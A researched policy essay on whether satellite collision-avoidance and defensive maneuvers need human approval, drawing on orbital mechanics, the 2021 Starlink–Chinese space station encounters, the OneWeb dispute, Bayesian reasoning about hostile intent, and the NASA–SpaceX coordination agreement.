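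Earth orbit is close enough that light delay doesn't matter much. Geostationary orbit is 35,786 kilometers up and light travels at about 299,792 kilometers a second, so a signal takes 0.12 seconds to come down and a command takes another 0.12 seconds to go up. Even if both went through a second geostationary satellite on the far side of the Earth, the round trip would take less than a second. For a satellite passing 550 kilometers overhead, the one-way delay is about two thousandths of a second. Light delay does rule out live control at Mars, where a signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to arrive.

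The essay also mentions the real obstacles. Someone has to see the threat on a screen, work out the geometry and get approval through the chain of command, and the speed of light doesn't affect how long those steps take.

### Where the hours go

A satellite can receive a command only when a ground station or relay satellite is in view. At an altitude of 550 kilometers, it stays above one station's horizon for about 12 minutes at most, and an operator with few stations may wait hours for another pass. *CAMmary* (2025), a review of methods for designing avoidance maneuvers, notes that even a fully automatic system on the ground has to wait for a pass to send its command. It still recommends automating on the ground, because computers there are far more powerful than those on satellites, so distance does not seem to be the problem.

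Better networks shorten the wait to contact a satellite. In *The Physics of Space Security*, Wright, Grego and Gronlund (2005) note that the United States can reach its satellites quickly through stations around the world, while a country with fewer stations could take much longer. Satellites that relay messages to each other by laser can avoid most of the wait. In *Automating Maneuvers*, Newman and Hejduk (2024) say such constellations are in almost continuous contact with the ground, so it hardly matters whether a calculation happens on board or on the ground.

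Working out where everything is takes longer. According to SpaceX's *Stargaze*, the company's account of its own tracking system, conventional sensors observe an object only a limited number of times a day. The US military's eight-hour screening cycle adds to the wait, and Newman and Hejduk advise operators to allow 16 hours in case their plan misses one cycle. Even a satellite that chose its maneuver in a millisecond would have to wait for the screening result or move without it, which Newman and Hejduk call irresponsible because the new path may lead into another satellite.

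Screening has become much faster. Since May 2025, the US civil traffic system, TraCSS, has returned results to its test users within two to five minutes, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *TraCSS Welcomes SpaceX as 10th Beta User*. NASA and SpaceX designed a prototype to screen in under a minute, so that an operator could download a satellite's plan, screen it and send back the result during a single ground contact. Faster screening gives a person more time to decide and also lets software act sooner.

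The delay for approval is the least documented because armed forces don't publish how long they need to authorize an evasive maneuver. They can shorten this delay by keeping someone on duty who has the authority to decide.

Jamming is the exception. If an attacker blocks every route for sending commands to a satellite, nobody can approve or stop a maneuver, and the satellite can only follow instructions it already has. The Space Review is right that autonomy may then be the only option, although the reason is blocked commands rather than signal delay.

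### The price of waiting

A late maneuver takes more fuel. Engineers measure a burn by how much it changes the satellite's speed, which they call delta-v and write Δv. If a satellite in low orbit speeds up by just one centimeter a second, 12 hours before a predicted close approach, it will end up about 1.3 kilometers from where it would have been:

3 × 0.01 m/s × 43,200 s ≈ 1,300 m

A forward push speeds the satellite up but leaves it behind where it would have been, because the push makes the orbit slightly larger and a larger orbit takes longer to complete. If v is the original speed, Δv the speed added, and T the time for one orbit, each new orbit takes about 3TΔv/v longer. At speed v, the satellite falls about 3TΔv behind on every orbit. With a 90-minute orbit and a push that adds one centimeter per second, that comes to 162 meters per orbit, or about 1.3 kilometers after eight orbits.

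The formula is exact only over whole orbits. For the first few minutes, the satellite moves ahead of where it would have been without the burn, at roughly the extra speed the burn gave it. It then climbs and slows, and starts to fall behind after about 18 minutes. Ten minutes after the burn, the formula overstates the distance about threefold and gives the wrong direction. For such short times, multiplying the extra speed by the time is close enough.

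| Time left before the close approach | Δv needed to move about 1 km |
| --- | --- |
| 3 days | 0.1 cm/s |
| 12 hours | 0.8 cm/s |
| 90 minutes (one orbit) | 6 cm/s |
| 10 minutes | 1.7 m/s |
| 1 minute | 17 m/s |

Delaying a maneuver from three days to 12 hours before a close approach adds less than one centimeter a second to the velocity change required. Delaying it from 12 hours to ten minutes makes the required change about 200 times larger. Reesman and Wilson (2020), of the Aerospace Corporation, a US nonprofit, put the total velocity change available to a CubeSat over its lifetime at no more than about 100 meters a second, and some CubeSats carry no propellant. A single dodge with a minute's notice could use a sixth of that 100 meters a second.

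The table also assumes that the engine delivers the whole push at once. Many satellites have weak electric thrusters, which limit how far they can move in a short time, however fast the software is. A thruster that added a millimeter per second of speed every second, which is high for the type, would move the satellite 180 meters in ten minutes and less than two meters in one minute.

NASA begins planning for a dangerous conjunction about three days ahead but usually waits until 24 to 12 hours ahead to make its final decision. An earlier burn would take less fuel, but the tracking data improves as the approach nears, and many conjunctions turn out not to need a maneuver. Waiting gives NASA's people time to decide and uses very little extra fuel.

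### From a week's notice to none

*Aerodynamic Collision Avoidance Manoeuvres in Very Low Earth Orbit* (2026) defines warning time as the time from the earliest moment a maneuver could begin until the closest approach, and lead time as the time from when the maneuver does begin until the closest approach. A person's decision has to fit into the difference between the two. The paper focuses on "short" warnings, which it defines as a few orbits, or several hours.

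The table below gives warning times for civil and military events. The times for attacks are mostly travel times, and the defender has less time than that because a person or an automated system must first detect the attack.

| Event | Warning | Can a person approve the response? | Would a maneuver help? | Source for the timing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary conjunction | About 7 days | Yes | Yes | Newman and Hejduk |
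| Conjunction created by an unannounced maneuver | 5 hours in one case | Yes, if someone is on duty | Yes | SpaceX |
| Hostile satellite approaching from far away in a similar orbit | Hours to weeks | Yes | Yes, at a cost | Reesman and Wilson |
| Ground-launched interceptor, geostationary target | Up to about 5 hours | Yes | Possibly | Reesman and Wilson |
| Ground-launched interceptor, low-orbit target | Under 10 minutes | Barely | Not against one that homes in | Reesman and Wilson |
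| Weapon already trailing its target | Possibly none | Only in advance | Probably not | Wright, Grego and Gronlund |
| High-power laser heating a satellite in low orbit | A few seconds or less | Only in advance | No | Wright, Grego and Gronlund |
| Laser damaging a camera | None | Only in advance | No | Wright, Grego and Gronlund |
| Jamming | Seconds or none | Yes, once it has started, unless it blocks commands | Rarely | Reesman and Wilson |

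SpaceX has offered a civil example of a short warning. In late 2025, a Starlink satellite was due to pass about 9,000 meters from another operator's satellite, whose flight path had not been shared. Five hours before the closest approach, the other satellite maneuvered, which cut the expected distance to about 60 meters. SpaceX's tracking system detected the change using Starlink satellites' star trackers, cameras that normally help determine which way the satellites are pointing. The Starlink satellite planned an avoidance maneuver within an hour. Breaking Defense's *SpaceX unveils ‘Stargaze’ space tracking system* (2026) describes a December scare involving a Chinese satellite, which may be the same event.

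SpaceX argues that the response might have failed if tracking had been less frequent, screening slower, or human approval necessary. The first two points are convincing, since an eight-hour screening cycle could easily have missed the whole event. The third depends on what approval involves. About four hours remained after the satellite reacted, so a velocity change of roughly two centimeters a second was enough to move it a kilometer. Another hour spent on the decision would have added about one centimeter a second. NASA's usual schedule would have been far too slow, because its decision point had already passed. But a controller on duty with the authority to act would have had plenty of time.

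Other operators can now get the same kind of warning. SatNews' *SpaceX Expands ‘Stargaze’ Free Space Safety Service for Commercial Satellite Operators* (2026) reports that SpaceX opened the service to them on August 25. However, the system does not track every object in the public radar catalogs, according to Starlink's *Stargaze* documentation.

### Can anyone sneak up on a satellite?

The attack in The Space Review's scenario normally takes far longer than seconds to set up. A hostile satellite first has to match the tilt of its target's orbit, which uses a lot of fuel, and then catch up with the target. Reesman and Wilson calculate that a satellite 500 kilometers up, starting on the opposite side of the Earth from its target, needs at least four hours if it rises and lets the target come around to it. If it drops and overtakes the target, it needs about 18 hours, because a faster descent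 would take it into the atmosphere. In geostationary orbit the same move can take days, and commercial satellites often spend weeks on it to save fuel. An attacker in a hurry would make unusually large burns that other operators would probably notice.

Those hours and days count as warning only if someone is watching and recognizes the threat. An attacker could park 100 kilometers away, look harmless, and wait. From there, closing at 10 meters a second would take almost three hours, and closing at 100 meters a second would take about 17 minutes. The faster attacker would have to start from one kilometer away to leave its target only ten seconds.

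By then a maneuver would be nearly useless. Moving a kilometer in ten seconds takes an average speed of 100 meters per second, and a large satellite whose engine adds 0.2 meters per second every second would move only ten meters. In the essay's example, letting the software decide would not save the satellite unless the satellite had some other defense. The useful decision was much earlier, when an unfamiliar satellite came within, say, 50 kilometers and people still had time to decide.

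Operators would also need to weigh whether to dodge at all. Reesman and Wilson point out that dodging uses fuel and often interrupts the satellite's work, which may be all the attacker wanted. If a satellite dodged every approach automatically, an opponent could use repeated feints to drain its fuel and keep it from working.

Crossing orbits are more dangerous because two satellites at the same altitude, in orbits with different tilts, can meet at two points at high speed without either having followed the other. An attacker could set up a pass that everyone predicts will miss by one kilometer, then close the gap with a burn of 1.7 meters a second ten minutes beforehand. The target could escape with a burn of about the same size if it detected the attacker's burn at once, but radars that see an object only a few times a day would not detect it in time. This is the strongest argument for letting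 a satellite dodge without waiting for human approval, provided its sensors can detect the attacker's burn and its engine is strong enough to respond. Even then, dodging would probably fail against a weapon that could steer itself to the target.

### Interceptors, lasers and jamming

Reesman and Wilson say that a missile can reach low orbit in under ten minutes. *China Space Attack Unstoppable* (2007) gives an older estimate of about 20 minutes. Detection can be quick. When India destroyed one of its own satellites in 2019, the US military saw the launch and immediately began notifying satellite operators, according to *US Military Was Immediately Aware of India's Anti-Satellite Missile Test*. An officer with a working link to the satellite and the authority to act might therefore be able to order a burn before impact.

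An evasive burn probably wouldn't help against a homing interceptor. Wright, Grego and Gronlund do not expect maneuvering to protect a satellite, because the interceptor steers toward its target and can usually maneuver better. Reesman and Wilson are somewhat more hopeful, because the interceptor carries limited fuel for correcting its course. In low orbit, the first view is better supported. A satellite that changes its speed by two meters a second is, ten minutes later, little more than a kilometer from where it would otherwise have been. In one of their examples, Wright, Grego and Gronlund allow an orbiting interceptor a speed change of 500 meters a second for homing, enough to make up that distance in a few seconds. Theresa Hitchens, then an analyst at the Center for Defense Information, said in 2007 that carrying enough fuel to escape was impractical even with timely warning.

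Dodging could work against a cruder weapon. Wright, Grego and Gronlund analyze a missile that releases a cloud of pellets into a satellite's path and cannot steer the cloud afterward. In their example, the cloud takes about 340 seconds to reach an altitude of 600 kilometers, when its radius could be a kilometer. A satellite heading for the center could avoid the cloud by changing its velocity by about three meters a second, if it fired its thrusters as soon as the missile released the pellets. Automatic reaction would help here, though Wright and colleagues doubt that a country with better options would choose such a weapon.

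A satellite in geostationary orbit has a better chance of escaping an attack. A missile from the ground takes up to about five hours to reach it, though Wright, Grego and Gronlund calculate that an interceptor already in low orbit could do so in an hour and a half if it had enough fuel. A satellite that changed its speed by ten meters a second five hours before the expected impact would end up about 200 kilometers from where the attacker first aimed. The attacker could track it and correct course, so escape is not certain, but people would have time to discuss what to do.

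A person has no time to respond when a laser hits a satellite's camera. As a high-resolution imaging satellite sweeps over a laser on the ground, the beam may fall on a given part of its sensor for only a tenth of a millisecond, and a strong enough laser can do permanent damage in that time. Engineers could protect the camera without moving the satellite. A shutter could block the beam if a second sensor spotted the laser first. Engineers could also put a material in the camera that turns opaque in intense light, which requires no decision by a person or a computer.

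Jamming starts just as suddenly, but it usually does no permanent damage, so an operator can respond after it begins. Breaking Defense's *As more nations seek counterspace chops, GPS jamming also rises* (2026) describes widespread jamming of receivers on the ground. This common form doesn't affect the GPS satellite, which could not fix the problem by changing its orbit. If someone jams the satellite's own receiver, software can switch frequency without a maneuver.

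Few maneuvers, then, are too urgent to wait for a human decision. The plausible ones are dodging a last-minute attack from a crossing orbit, dodging a pellet cloud, and responding to a threat after jamming has cut the satellite's link to the ground. All three are military, and nobody has publicly shown that a satellite could do the first two. Most other responses that must be instant, such as closing a shutter, carry much less risk of hitting someone else's satellite.

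### Too fast, or too many?

Civil operators, by contrast, mostly automate to keep the workload manageable and limit staff, as Newman and Hejduk explain for large constellations. If a person spent ten minutes on each of Starlink's 1,100 or so daily avoidance maneuvers, SpaceX would need about 23 people working eight-hour shifts every day. It would need about 2,300 for the 110,000 maneuvers a day that a million satellites might make.

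A large enough backlog of alerts can leave too little time for a decision. If a single controller takes ten minutes per decision and alerts arrive faster than that, the queue grows, and a conjunction that came with five hours' notice may reach the front with ten minutes left. Military operators could face the same problem. Wright, Grego and Gronlund warn that weapons trailing many satellites could attack them almost simultaneously.

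An operator with too many decisions can, as Oktenli proposes, send a person only the large or ambiguous ones, most of which still leave hours to decide. Better tracking would also reduce the number of alerts, and the operator could hire more people. None of this helps when only seconds remain, because any human approval must then be given in advance. A company that wants to remove people from decisions with four hours to spare should have to show how many such decisions it faces and what staffing them would cost.

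## What happens when others cannot tell why a satellite moved?

Radars and telescopes can show how a satellite's path has changed, but not why. When another satellite moves closer to an operator's own, the cause may be a routine climb, an automatic avoidance maneuver, a fault or an attack, and the operator may have to respond before finding out which. The best-documented case involved a space station with three people on board.

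### Two Starlink satellites and China's space station

In a formal diplomatic message, *Note verbale dated 3 December 2021 from the Permanent Mission of China* (2021), China complained to the UN secretary-general that its new space station had twice had to avoid Starlink satellites that year. The station was in a nearly circular orbit about 390 kilometers up, tilted 41.5 degrees to the equator.

Starlink-1095 had been orbiting at about 555 kilometers since April 2020. Between May 16 and June 24, 2021, it descended to about 382 kilometers and stayed there. On July 1, it came close to China's space station, which maneuvered out of the way that evening. On October 21, Starlink-2305 approached the station while continuously changing its orbit. China wrote that the satellite's "manoeuvre strategy was unknown" and that errors in its predicted orbit were hard to assess, so the station moved again.

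China filed the complaint under Article V of the Outer Space Treaty, which covers dangers to astronauts, and quoted Article VI to argue that the United States is responsible for SpaceX's actions. Article V calls for immediate notice, but China sent its complaint five months after the July encounter and six weeks after the October one.

Jonathan McDowell, an astrophysicist who tracks satellites, checked the complaint against public orbit data. In Jonathan's Space Report (2022), he confirmed that both close passes would have happened as China described.

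| | July 1, 2021 | October 21, 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satellite | Starlink-1095, on its way down to disposal | Starlink-2305, climbing after launch |
| Station's maneuver (UTC) | 09:50 | About 03:16 |
| Expected close pass (UTC) | About 13:15 | About 22:00 |
| Time between the two | Almost 3.5 hours | Almost 19 hours |
| Distance if the station had not moved | 1 km or less | Within 1 km |
| Avoidance burn by the Starlink satellite | Apparently a small one, at about the same time | None apparent |

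The United States replied through its Permanent Mission to the United Nations in *Note verbale dated 28 January 2022* (2022). US Space Command "did not estimate a significant probability of collision" in either case, according to the English text quoted in The Space Review's *The Starlink-China Space Station near-collision* (2022). Neither approach met its emergency criteria, so it sent no emergency warning. The United States added that it had been sending China such warnings since November 2014 and would have contacted China's designated contact point if the risk had been high.

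China rejected this. Foreign Ministry spokesman Zhao Lijian said the United States was in no position to set the emergency threshold unilaterally, according to a report carried by Copernical. SatNews (2026) reported that China was still citing the encounters at the UN Security Council more than four years later.

The governments also disagree about whether China tried to contact the United States. Zhao said that Chinese authorities had emailed the American side several times after the incidents and received no reply, according to SpaceNews (2022). The United States said it was unaware of any attempt by China to contact Space Command, SpaceX or any other American body before the December complaint. Both statements could be true if nobody on the American side read the emails. But neither government claims that the two sides communicated before the station moved.

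SpaceX had a similar problem. Bill Gerstenmaier, a vice president, said in November 2021 that the company checked for close approaches to the Chinese station but didn't know exactly whom to contact. It gave the information to the State Department, and he didn't know what happened after that. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that Space Command has said it rarely, if ever, got a response from the Chinese contact point.

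### How both governments could be right about the risk

A pass at one kilometer can be alarming or trivial depending on how well the observer knows the two paths. If the station and the satellite have a combined radius of 30 meters, the simplified formula for the probability of collision (Pc) gives about 4 in 100 million when the uncertainty is 200 meters and about 3 in 10,000 when it is one kilometer. The second Pc is above the usual industry threshold. If the US military had SpaceX's planned path and China had only tracking data, they could honestly have reached different conclusions. The figures here are illustrative, since neither government has published its own.

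Continuous thrust makes the uncertainty far worse. Starlink satellites climb slowly on weak electric thrusters, typically by about 4.7 kilometers a day, according to SpaceX's *Starlink Conjunction Avoidance with Crewed Space Stations* (2022). An observer might not know whether such a satellite will keep climbing or stop and coast. After a time t, the two possibilities put it at points along its orbit separated by roughly

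¾ · n · c · t²

where n is the satellite's angular speed (about 0.00113 radians a second at this altitude) and c is its climb rate (about 0.054 meters a second). Over the 19 hours before the October pass, that comes to about 215 kilometers. China could not have known from tracking alone which of these positions to expect, and a station crew can't wait for the answer.

McDowell likewise wrote that nobody can reliably predict close passes when a satellite keeps changing its orbit in this way. He thought SpaceX expected others to trust its satellites to dodge, and that this might be good enough for most spacecraft but not for those carrying people. His distances are estimates too, because public orbit data can be off by a kilometer or more. SpaceNews found that independent analysts did not agree on how close either pass would have been.

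COMSPOC, a space-tracking company, also found that Starlink satellites accounted for only about 7% of close approaches to the station. Most involved debris, some of it from China's own anti-satellite test in 2007. Debris has no engine, however, so nobody has to guess whether it will maneuver.

In its April 2022 memo, SpaceX gave more detail about those plans, describing a keep-out zone around each crewed station that extends 5 kilometers up and down, 40 kilometers to each side, and 1,000 kilometers ahead and behind. Planners choose a satellite's departure date weeks in advance so that its path stays outside the zone. A pass at one kilometer would be well inside that zone. SpaceX may not have used the same zone in 2021, or an unannounced maneuver by the station may have disrupted its plans. China's human spaceflight office began publishing daily orbit data for the station in February 2022,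 according to The Space Review.

The United States has not explained its emergency criteria. NASA considers moving the International Space Station when an object is due to enter a box around it about 4 kilometers deep and 50 kilometers long and wide. If McDowell was right, both passes would have fallen inside such a box. Nobody has shown whether the State Department passed SpaceX's information on to China. It is also unclear whether Starlink's automatic avoidance system did anything in either case.

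### OneWeb and the system that somebody switched off

An earlier dispute may help explain the automatic system. In early April 2021, a new satellite from OneWeb, a rival internet constellation, passed Starlink-1546 at an altitude of about 450 kilometers while climbing toward 1,200 kilometers, according to CircleID's *Avoiding Low-Earth Orbit Collisions* (2021).

Chris McLaughlin, OneWeb's head of government affairs, told The Verge that SpaceX had disabled automatic avoidance on its satellite so that OneWeb's could maneuver safely. According to SpaceNews, he later told The Wall Street Journal that SpaceX had said it couldn't do anything to avoid a collision and so had switched the system off. SpaceX (2021) told the FCC that OneWeb had asked for the system to be off during its maneuver, and that the event was neither urgent nor a close call. The satellites passed about 1.1 kilometers apart.

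The companies disagree about who proposed switching off the system and how dangerous the pass was, but both say Starlink's automation was off while OneWeb moved. McLaughlin told the NZ Herald that OneWeb's engineers would not leave the encounter to full automation: "We had no idea how it worked." He also told reporters that an operator without such a system "won't understand what yours is trying to do", according to The Independent's *Elon Musk’s SpaceX ‘close call’ crash suddenly becomes much more mysterious*. He had a commercial reason to criticize SpaceX, but he was right that OneWeb could not plan around a satellite whose next move it could not predict.

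In 2019, The Space Review reported that SpaceX used automatic avoidance only on satellites that had reached their operational orbits. Under that policy, the system would have been off on both satellites that approached the Chinese station, since one was descending and the other climbing. But Starlink-1546 was also well below the usual operating altitude of about 550 kilometers, and its system must have been on for OneWeb to ask SpaceX to switch it off. SpaceX had therefore probably dropped the restriction by April 2021. That August, it told the FCC that its satellites could plan avoidance maneuvers without human input, with people overseeing them.

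The small burn McDowell noticed in July could therefore have been automatic, though a person could also have ordered it. The apparent lack of a burn in October is even harder to interpret. The station had moved almost 19 hours before the expected pass, so the software may have had nothing left to avoid.

The more recent cases are no clearer. In December 2025, SpaceX executive Michael Nicolls said that a satellite from a Chinese commercial launch had passed about 200 meters from Starlink-6079, and that nobody had coordinated the launch with existing operators, according to IBTimes UK's *Starlink Executive Says China's Satellite Launch Lacked 'Coordination,' Risking Everyone in Space*. The launch company, CAS Space, replied that it chooses launch times to avoid known objects. Public tracking data confirm a close pass but only partly support SpaceX's account, according to Particle.news' *Starlink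 Says Chinese Payload Passed 200 Meters From Its Satellite*. Nobody has claimed that the new satellite maneuvered toward the Starlink one, so the case mainly shows poor coordination. The other late-2025 case that SpaceX reported is a better example of an unexplained maneuver. Another operator's burn cut the miss distance from 9,000 meters to about 60 meters, and SpaceX detected the maneuver, but tracking could not show its purpose.

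### When both satellites dodge

Two good avoidance systems can cancel out each other's maneuvers. Suppose satellites A and B are at the same altitude in orbits that cross at right angles, and in 12 hours they will pass 60 meters apart. Both are programmed to respond with a forward push that adds one centimeter per second to their speed, which makes a satellite reach the crossing point about 1.3 kilometers behind schedule. The table shows how close they then come.

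| | B holds course | B makes the burn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A holds course** | 60 meters | About 1 km |
| **A makes the burn** | About 1 km | Still 60 meters |

If both satellites make the burn, both arrive late by the same amount and the danger is unchanged. Each operator's check will have found the new path safe, because it compared that path with the other satellite's old one. If one satellite happened to push forward and the other backward, they would pass about two kilometers apart.

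Consistent criteria, which the 2019 UN guidelines encourage, don't solve this. If two satellites in mirror-image situations run the same program, they will make mirror-image choices, so a shared rule has to treat them differently.

The systems could also try again. Suppose each picks a direction at random, and they repeat the attempt after each eight-hour screening cycle if they are still too close. They have a one in two chance of picking the same direction each time, so after three rounds, or a full day, they would still be too close one time in eight. Each burn also invalidates the forecasts used by the other operator and any third operator nearby.

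Something like this may have happened on July 1, 2021. The station and Starlink-1095 missed each other, but if McDowell is right about the small burn, both moved at about the same time, apparently without either operator knowing what the other intended.

The outcome is no better if each operator expects the other to move, because both hold course and the satellites stay in the upper-left cell. After the exchange between Washington and Beijing, Breaking Defense (2022) noted that the US had no rule on who should move when both satellites can maneuver.

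One operator must therefore be required to hold course, because the other can plan a safe path only if it knows where the first satellite will be. Similarly, when two ships are crossing, one gives way and the other has to keep its course and speed. NASA and SpaceX have an agreement of this kind, and in 2025 China's space agency asked NASA to "hold still" while it maneuvered (Werner, 2025, *China and U.S. take initial steps toward space-traffic coordination*).

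A rule to hold course has to cover routine burns as well as collision-avoidance maneuvers. When a station raises its orbit by one kilometer, it falls about 9.4 kilometers farther behind its old schedule on each orbit. After a week, or about 110 orbits, it is more than 1,000 kilometers from where forecasters expected it. SpaceX uses a similar example in its memo to explain why it needs stations to announce their burns.

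The operator that holds course also needs a backup plan in case the other satellite's engine fails. SpaceX's practice of taking over responsibility late in an encounter provides one, because a Starlink satellite can still move if the other satellite's maneuver fails or falls short. This works only if both operators know when responsibility transfers. If one side's clock or message is wrong, both satellites could move at once, or neither could move at all.

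### Was it deliberate?

Armed forces also have to consider that a satellite may be approaching to do harm. Schaffer (2017), then director of space strategy and plans in the office of the US under secretary of defense for policy, argued in *The Role of Space Norms in Protection and Defense* that norms help them judge whether it is. If states agree on what normal behavior is and generally follow it in peacetime, a breach during a crisis is probably deliberate. She didn't expect norms to stop a determined attacker, but thought an attacker would stand out more if other satellites followed them. She also warned that reacting too little or too much to odd behavior could endanger peace.

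Her argument depends on innocent breaches being rare. Autonomy could make them common, because software can move a satellite close to another without anyone choosing to approach it.

A made-up example shows how much this matters. Suppose that 5% of the foreign satellites an armed force is watching are hostile, and that a hostile one has a 50% chance of making a close approach during some period. Let q be the chance that an innocent satellite does the same. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an approaching satellite is hostile is

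(0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × q)

The table gives the results for 1,000 satellites, first when people plan every approach and then when automation makes innocent approaches ten times as common.

| | q = 1% | q = 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hostile satellites that approach (of 50) | 25 | 25 |
| Innocent satellites that approach (of 950) | 9.5 | 95 |
| Chance that an approaching satellite is hostile | 72% | 21% |

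Nothing about the hostile satellites has changed. An approach that once suggested an attack now probably has an innocent explanation.

Observers who know this should raise fewer false alarms, because they would treat an approach as a reason to look more closely and would not assume an attack. But a force that still believed the old 1% figure would assign a 72% chance of hostility to each of the 120 approaching satellites, even though 95 of them were not hostile. Automation would then cause about ten times as many false alarms as before.

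The lower figure also helps a real attacker. A government could blame a deliberate approach on software, and outsiders who knew only about the approach would have to accept that this was probably true. The government would still be responsible for the activity under Article VI, but its opponent would find it harder to persuade allies that the approach was an attack. An attacker could prepare the excuse by programming satellites to make harmless close approaches in peacetime until nobody paid attention to them.

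Knowing about automation also reassures people least in a crisis, when they most need reassurance. If a crisis led an observer to think that 30% of the satellites were hostile instead of 5%, an approach would imply a 68% chance of hostility, even if 10% of innocent satellites made such approaches. That is almost as high as the chance in the 1% case before the crisis.

### Better evidence than distance

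The 10% figure is more plausible for some approaches than for others. Brief passes in low orbit are already so common that observers can infer almost nothing about intent from them. Two satellites pass within a kilometer of each other every 22 seconds, or about 3,900 times a day, according to Semafor's *Chinese and Starlink satellites nearly collide in space* (2025). But collision avoidance software would not need to match another satellite's orbit and remain beside it for days, so someone probably ordered that, even if software chose the individual burns. The purpose could still be inspection or repair.

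Observers can also check whether the satellite had anything to avoid. A real avoidance burn should increase its distance from some object. If a satellite maneuvered toward a military satellite when no known object was threatening it, the software excuse would be weaker. This check requires good tracking data and the planned paths of other satellites, which SpaceX says Chinese and Russian operators often don't share. It is also less useful when an operator sets a very low threshold for maneuvering, since almost any burn could then be a response to some remote risk.

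A satellite's behavior after an approach is often more revealing than the approach itself. Suppose that the target moves away, and that a hostile satellite would follow it 60% of the time but an innocent one only 2% of the time. In the example with frequent automated approaches, 15 of the 25 hostile satellites and about 2 of the 95 innocent ones would follow. A satellite that followed would have an 89% chance of being hostile, up from 21%. This test takes time and uses the target's fuel, so it suits a slow approach better than a fast crossing.

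In *Movement as Meaning* (2026), Fletcher-Jones, a retired Royal Air Force officer and former ballet dancer, proposes drawing more meaning from the movement itself. He argues that analysts can calculate what a satellite did but have no shared vocabulary for how it moved or what that communicated. He adapts a system for describing dance, which covers qualities such as direction, effort and tempo, and applies it to cases including Russian proximity operations and a cooperative servicing mission.

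A common vocabulary could help analysts compare cases, but autonomy makes it risky to infer intent from how a satellite moves. A slow, careful approach may occur because a programmer wanted to save fuel, and an abrupt turn may occur because a safety filter overrode a neural network. The same software could fly a satellite along the same path for a friendly inspection or the first stage of an attack.

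### Hostile intent and the rules of engagement

These probabilities matter because armed forces decide in advance what evidence will justify a response. Rules of engagement are orders that set out when and how commanders may use force. In *Rethinking Rules of Engagement for Space*, Clayton Swope of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, explains that American standing rules normally let commanders defend their forces against an imminent threat if the response is necessary and proportionate. He thinks a missile fired at a military satellite clearly qualifies as an imminent threat, but finds other cases less clear, such as an imaging satellite that helps an enemy aim at troops on the ground.

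An approaching satellite is harder to judge than a missile because it may have a harmless purpose. Schaffer suggests that breaches of norms could help define hostile intent and trigger defensive measures. The probability needed to justify a measure depends on what it would cost to be wrong. As a rough guide, let L be the harm from failing to respond to a real attack, and C the harm from responding to an innocent satellite. Responding does less expected harm than waiting if the probability of hostility p satisfies

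p > C / (C + L)

If destroying an innocent satellite would be as bad as losing one's own, p has to exceed 50% to justify an attack. The approach at 72% would pass this test, but the one at 21% would not. Moving out of the way is a much smaller loss. If C is one-twentieth of L, p only has to exceed about 5%, so moving is worthwhile in both cases. An increase in innocent approaches therefore weakens the case for attacking far more than the case for dodging. The law is stricter than this calculation because a commander also has to show that force was necessary, which is difficult if the threatened satellite could have moved away.

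Swope also warns that using counterspace weapons could be misinterpreted and lead to escalation, particularly because some satellites provide warning of nuclear attack. C could then be much larger than the price of one satellite. If C were four times L, even a 72% chance of hostility would not justify destroying the approaching satellite.

A rule based only on distance or timing would perform badly under these conditions. Schaffer gives a hypothetical example in which surveillance systems need 24 hours to register a change of orbit, so a maneuver that causes a dangerously close approach sooner than that could count as provocative. Ordinary traffic now regularly produces close approaches soon after unannounced maneuvers, and SpaceX counted 164,000 of them in half a year. If just one in a hundred was dangerously close, the rule would flag about nine provocations a day against that company's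 fleet alone.

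## What would declaring an autonomous mode involve?

An operator could reduce this guesswork for other operators by announcing in advance that its satellites may maneuver without a person approving each move, and what limits apply to those maneuvers. No operator appears to publish a complete declaration of this kind. The closest example is an agreement between NASA and SpaceX that covers only the two of them.

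### NASA holds course and Starlink moves

NASA and SpaceX signed a *Nonreimbursable Space Act Agreement* in January 2021. In it, SpaceX discloses that Starlink satellites assess collision risks and carry out avoidance maneuvers automatically. SpaceX takes responsibility for moving its satellite when it is due to pass too close to a NASA spacecraft, and NASA agrees to keep its spacecraft on the planned path so that the two don't maneuver into each other. If the Starlink satellite can't maneuver, for example because its engine or guidance has failed, the NASA spacecraft may have to move instead.

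This only works if each side knows where the other is going. SpaceX provides predicted paths at least three times a day, and NASA provides screening results equally often. NASA also contacts SpaceX if one of its missions needs to make an unscreened maneuver within the next 24 hours, and gives at least eight hours' notice of an emergency change of path. Eight hours allows about one exchange if they are evenly spaced, and NASA can ask SpaceX to send extra conjunction messages to the Starlink satellites in between. When a Starlink satellite can no longer maneuver, SpaceX marks it as non-maneuverable on Space-Track.org "as soon as practical".

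SpaceX tries to avoid the need for a dodge near the International Space Station. It plans its flights so that no Starlink satellite enters the zone extending 2 kilometers above and below the station and 25 kilometers in the other directions.

These are promises to make "reasonable efforts", and breaking one gives neither side a new legal claim. The agreement lasts ten years, so it should run until January 2031. Either side can leave with 180 days' written notice, and any change needs both signatures. There is no public sign that the two sides have changed it or that either has left, so it is probably still in force. But parts of it have aged. SpaceX was aiming for about 1,500 satellites when it was signed and now has more than seven times as many, and its listed contacts are individual people, who may change jobs long before 2031.

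The agreement has large gaps as a declaration of autonomous mode. It doesn't include the probability of collision that triggers a maneuver, or limits on how large or how late the maneuver may be. NASA also doesn't learn whether a person or a program chose any particular burn. NASA's announcement of the deal said that Starlink satellites would move "autonomously or manually", which suggests that the agency cared more about which side would move than about whether a person or a program made the decision. The agreement also has an exception for the period soon after launch, when Starlink's automatic avoidance "is not fully available" and the two sides rely on choosing a safe launch time.

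Other operators can read all this because US law requires NASA to publish the agreement. But it contains no commitments between SpaceX and those operators, so China's space station crew couldn't have relied on it in 2021.

### What other operators can already find out

The standard format for Conjunction Data Messages has a field for whether each object can maneuver, which can be set to yes, no or not applicable. "Yes" could describe a Starlink satellite that dodges on its own or a university satellite whose only controller is unavailable. Two satellites marked "yes" are also the pair most likely to dodge into each other, and the field doesn't help their operators avoid that. The format also has room for an operator's phone number and email address. Slides on space data standards from the Secure World Foundation (2023) list maneuvers, spacecraft characteristics and a "phonebook" of operators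 as separate kinds of data, so an operator publishing all three might need more than one format.

A shared flight path is more useful, particularly when it includes planned burns, but software can't list a burn it hasn't chosen yet. An autonomous satellite's path is a forecast of where the satellite will go if nothing comes too close, and that forecast can become wrong just when another operator needs it.

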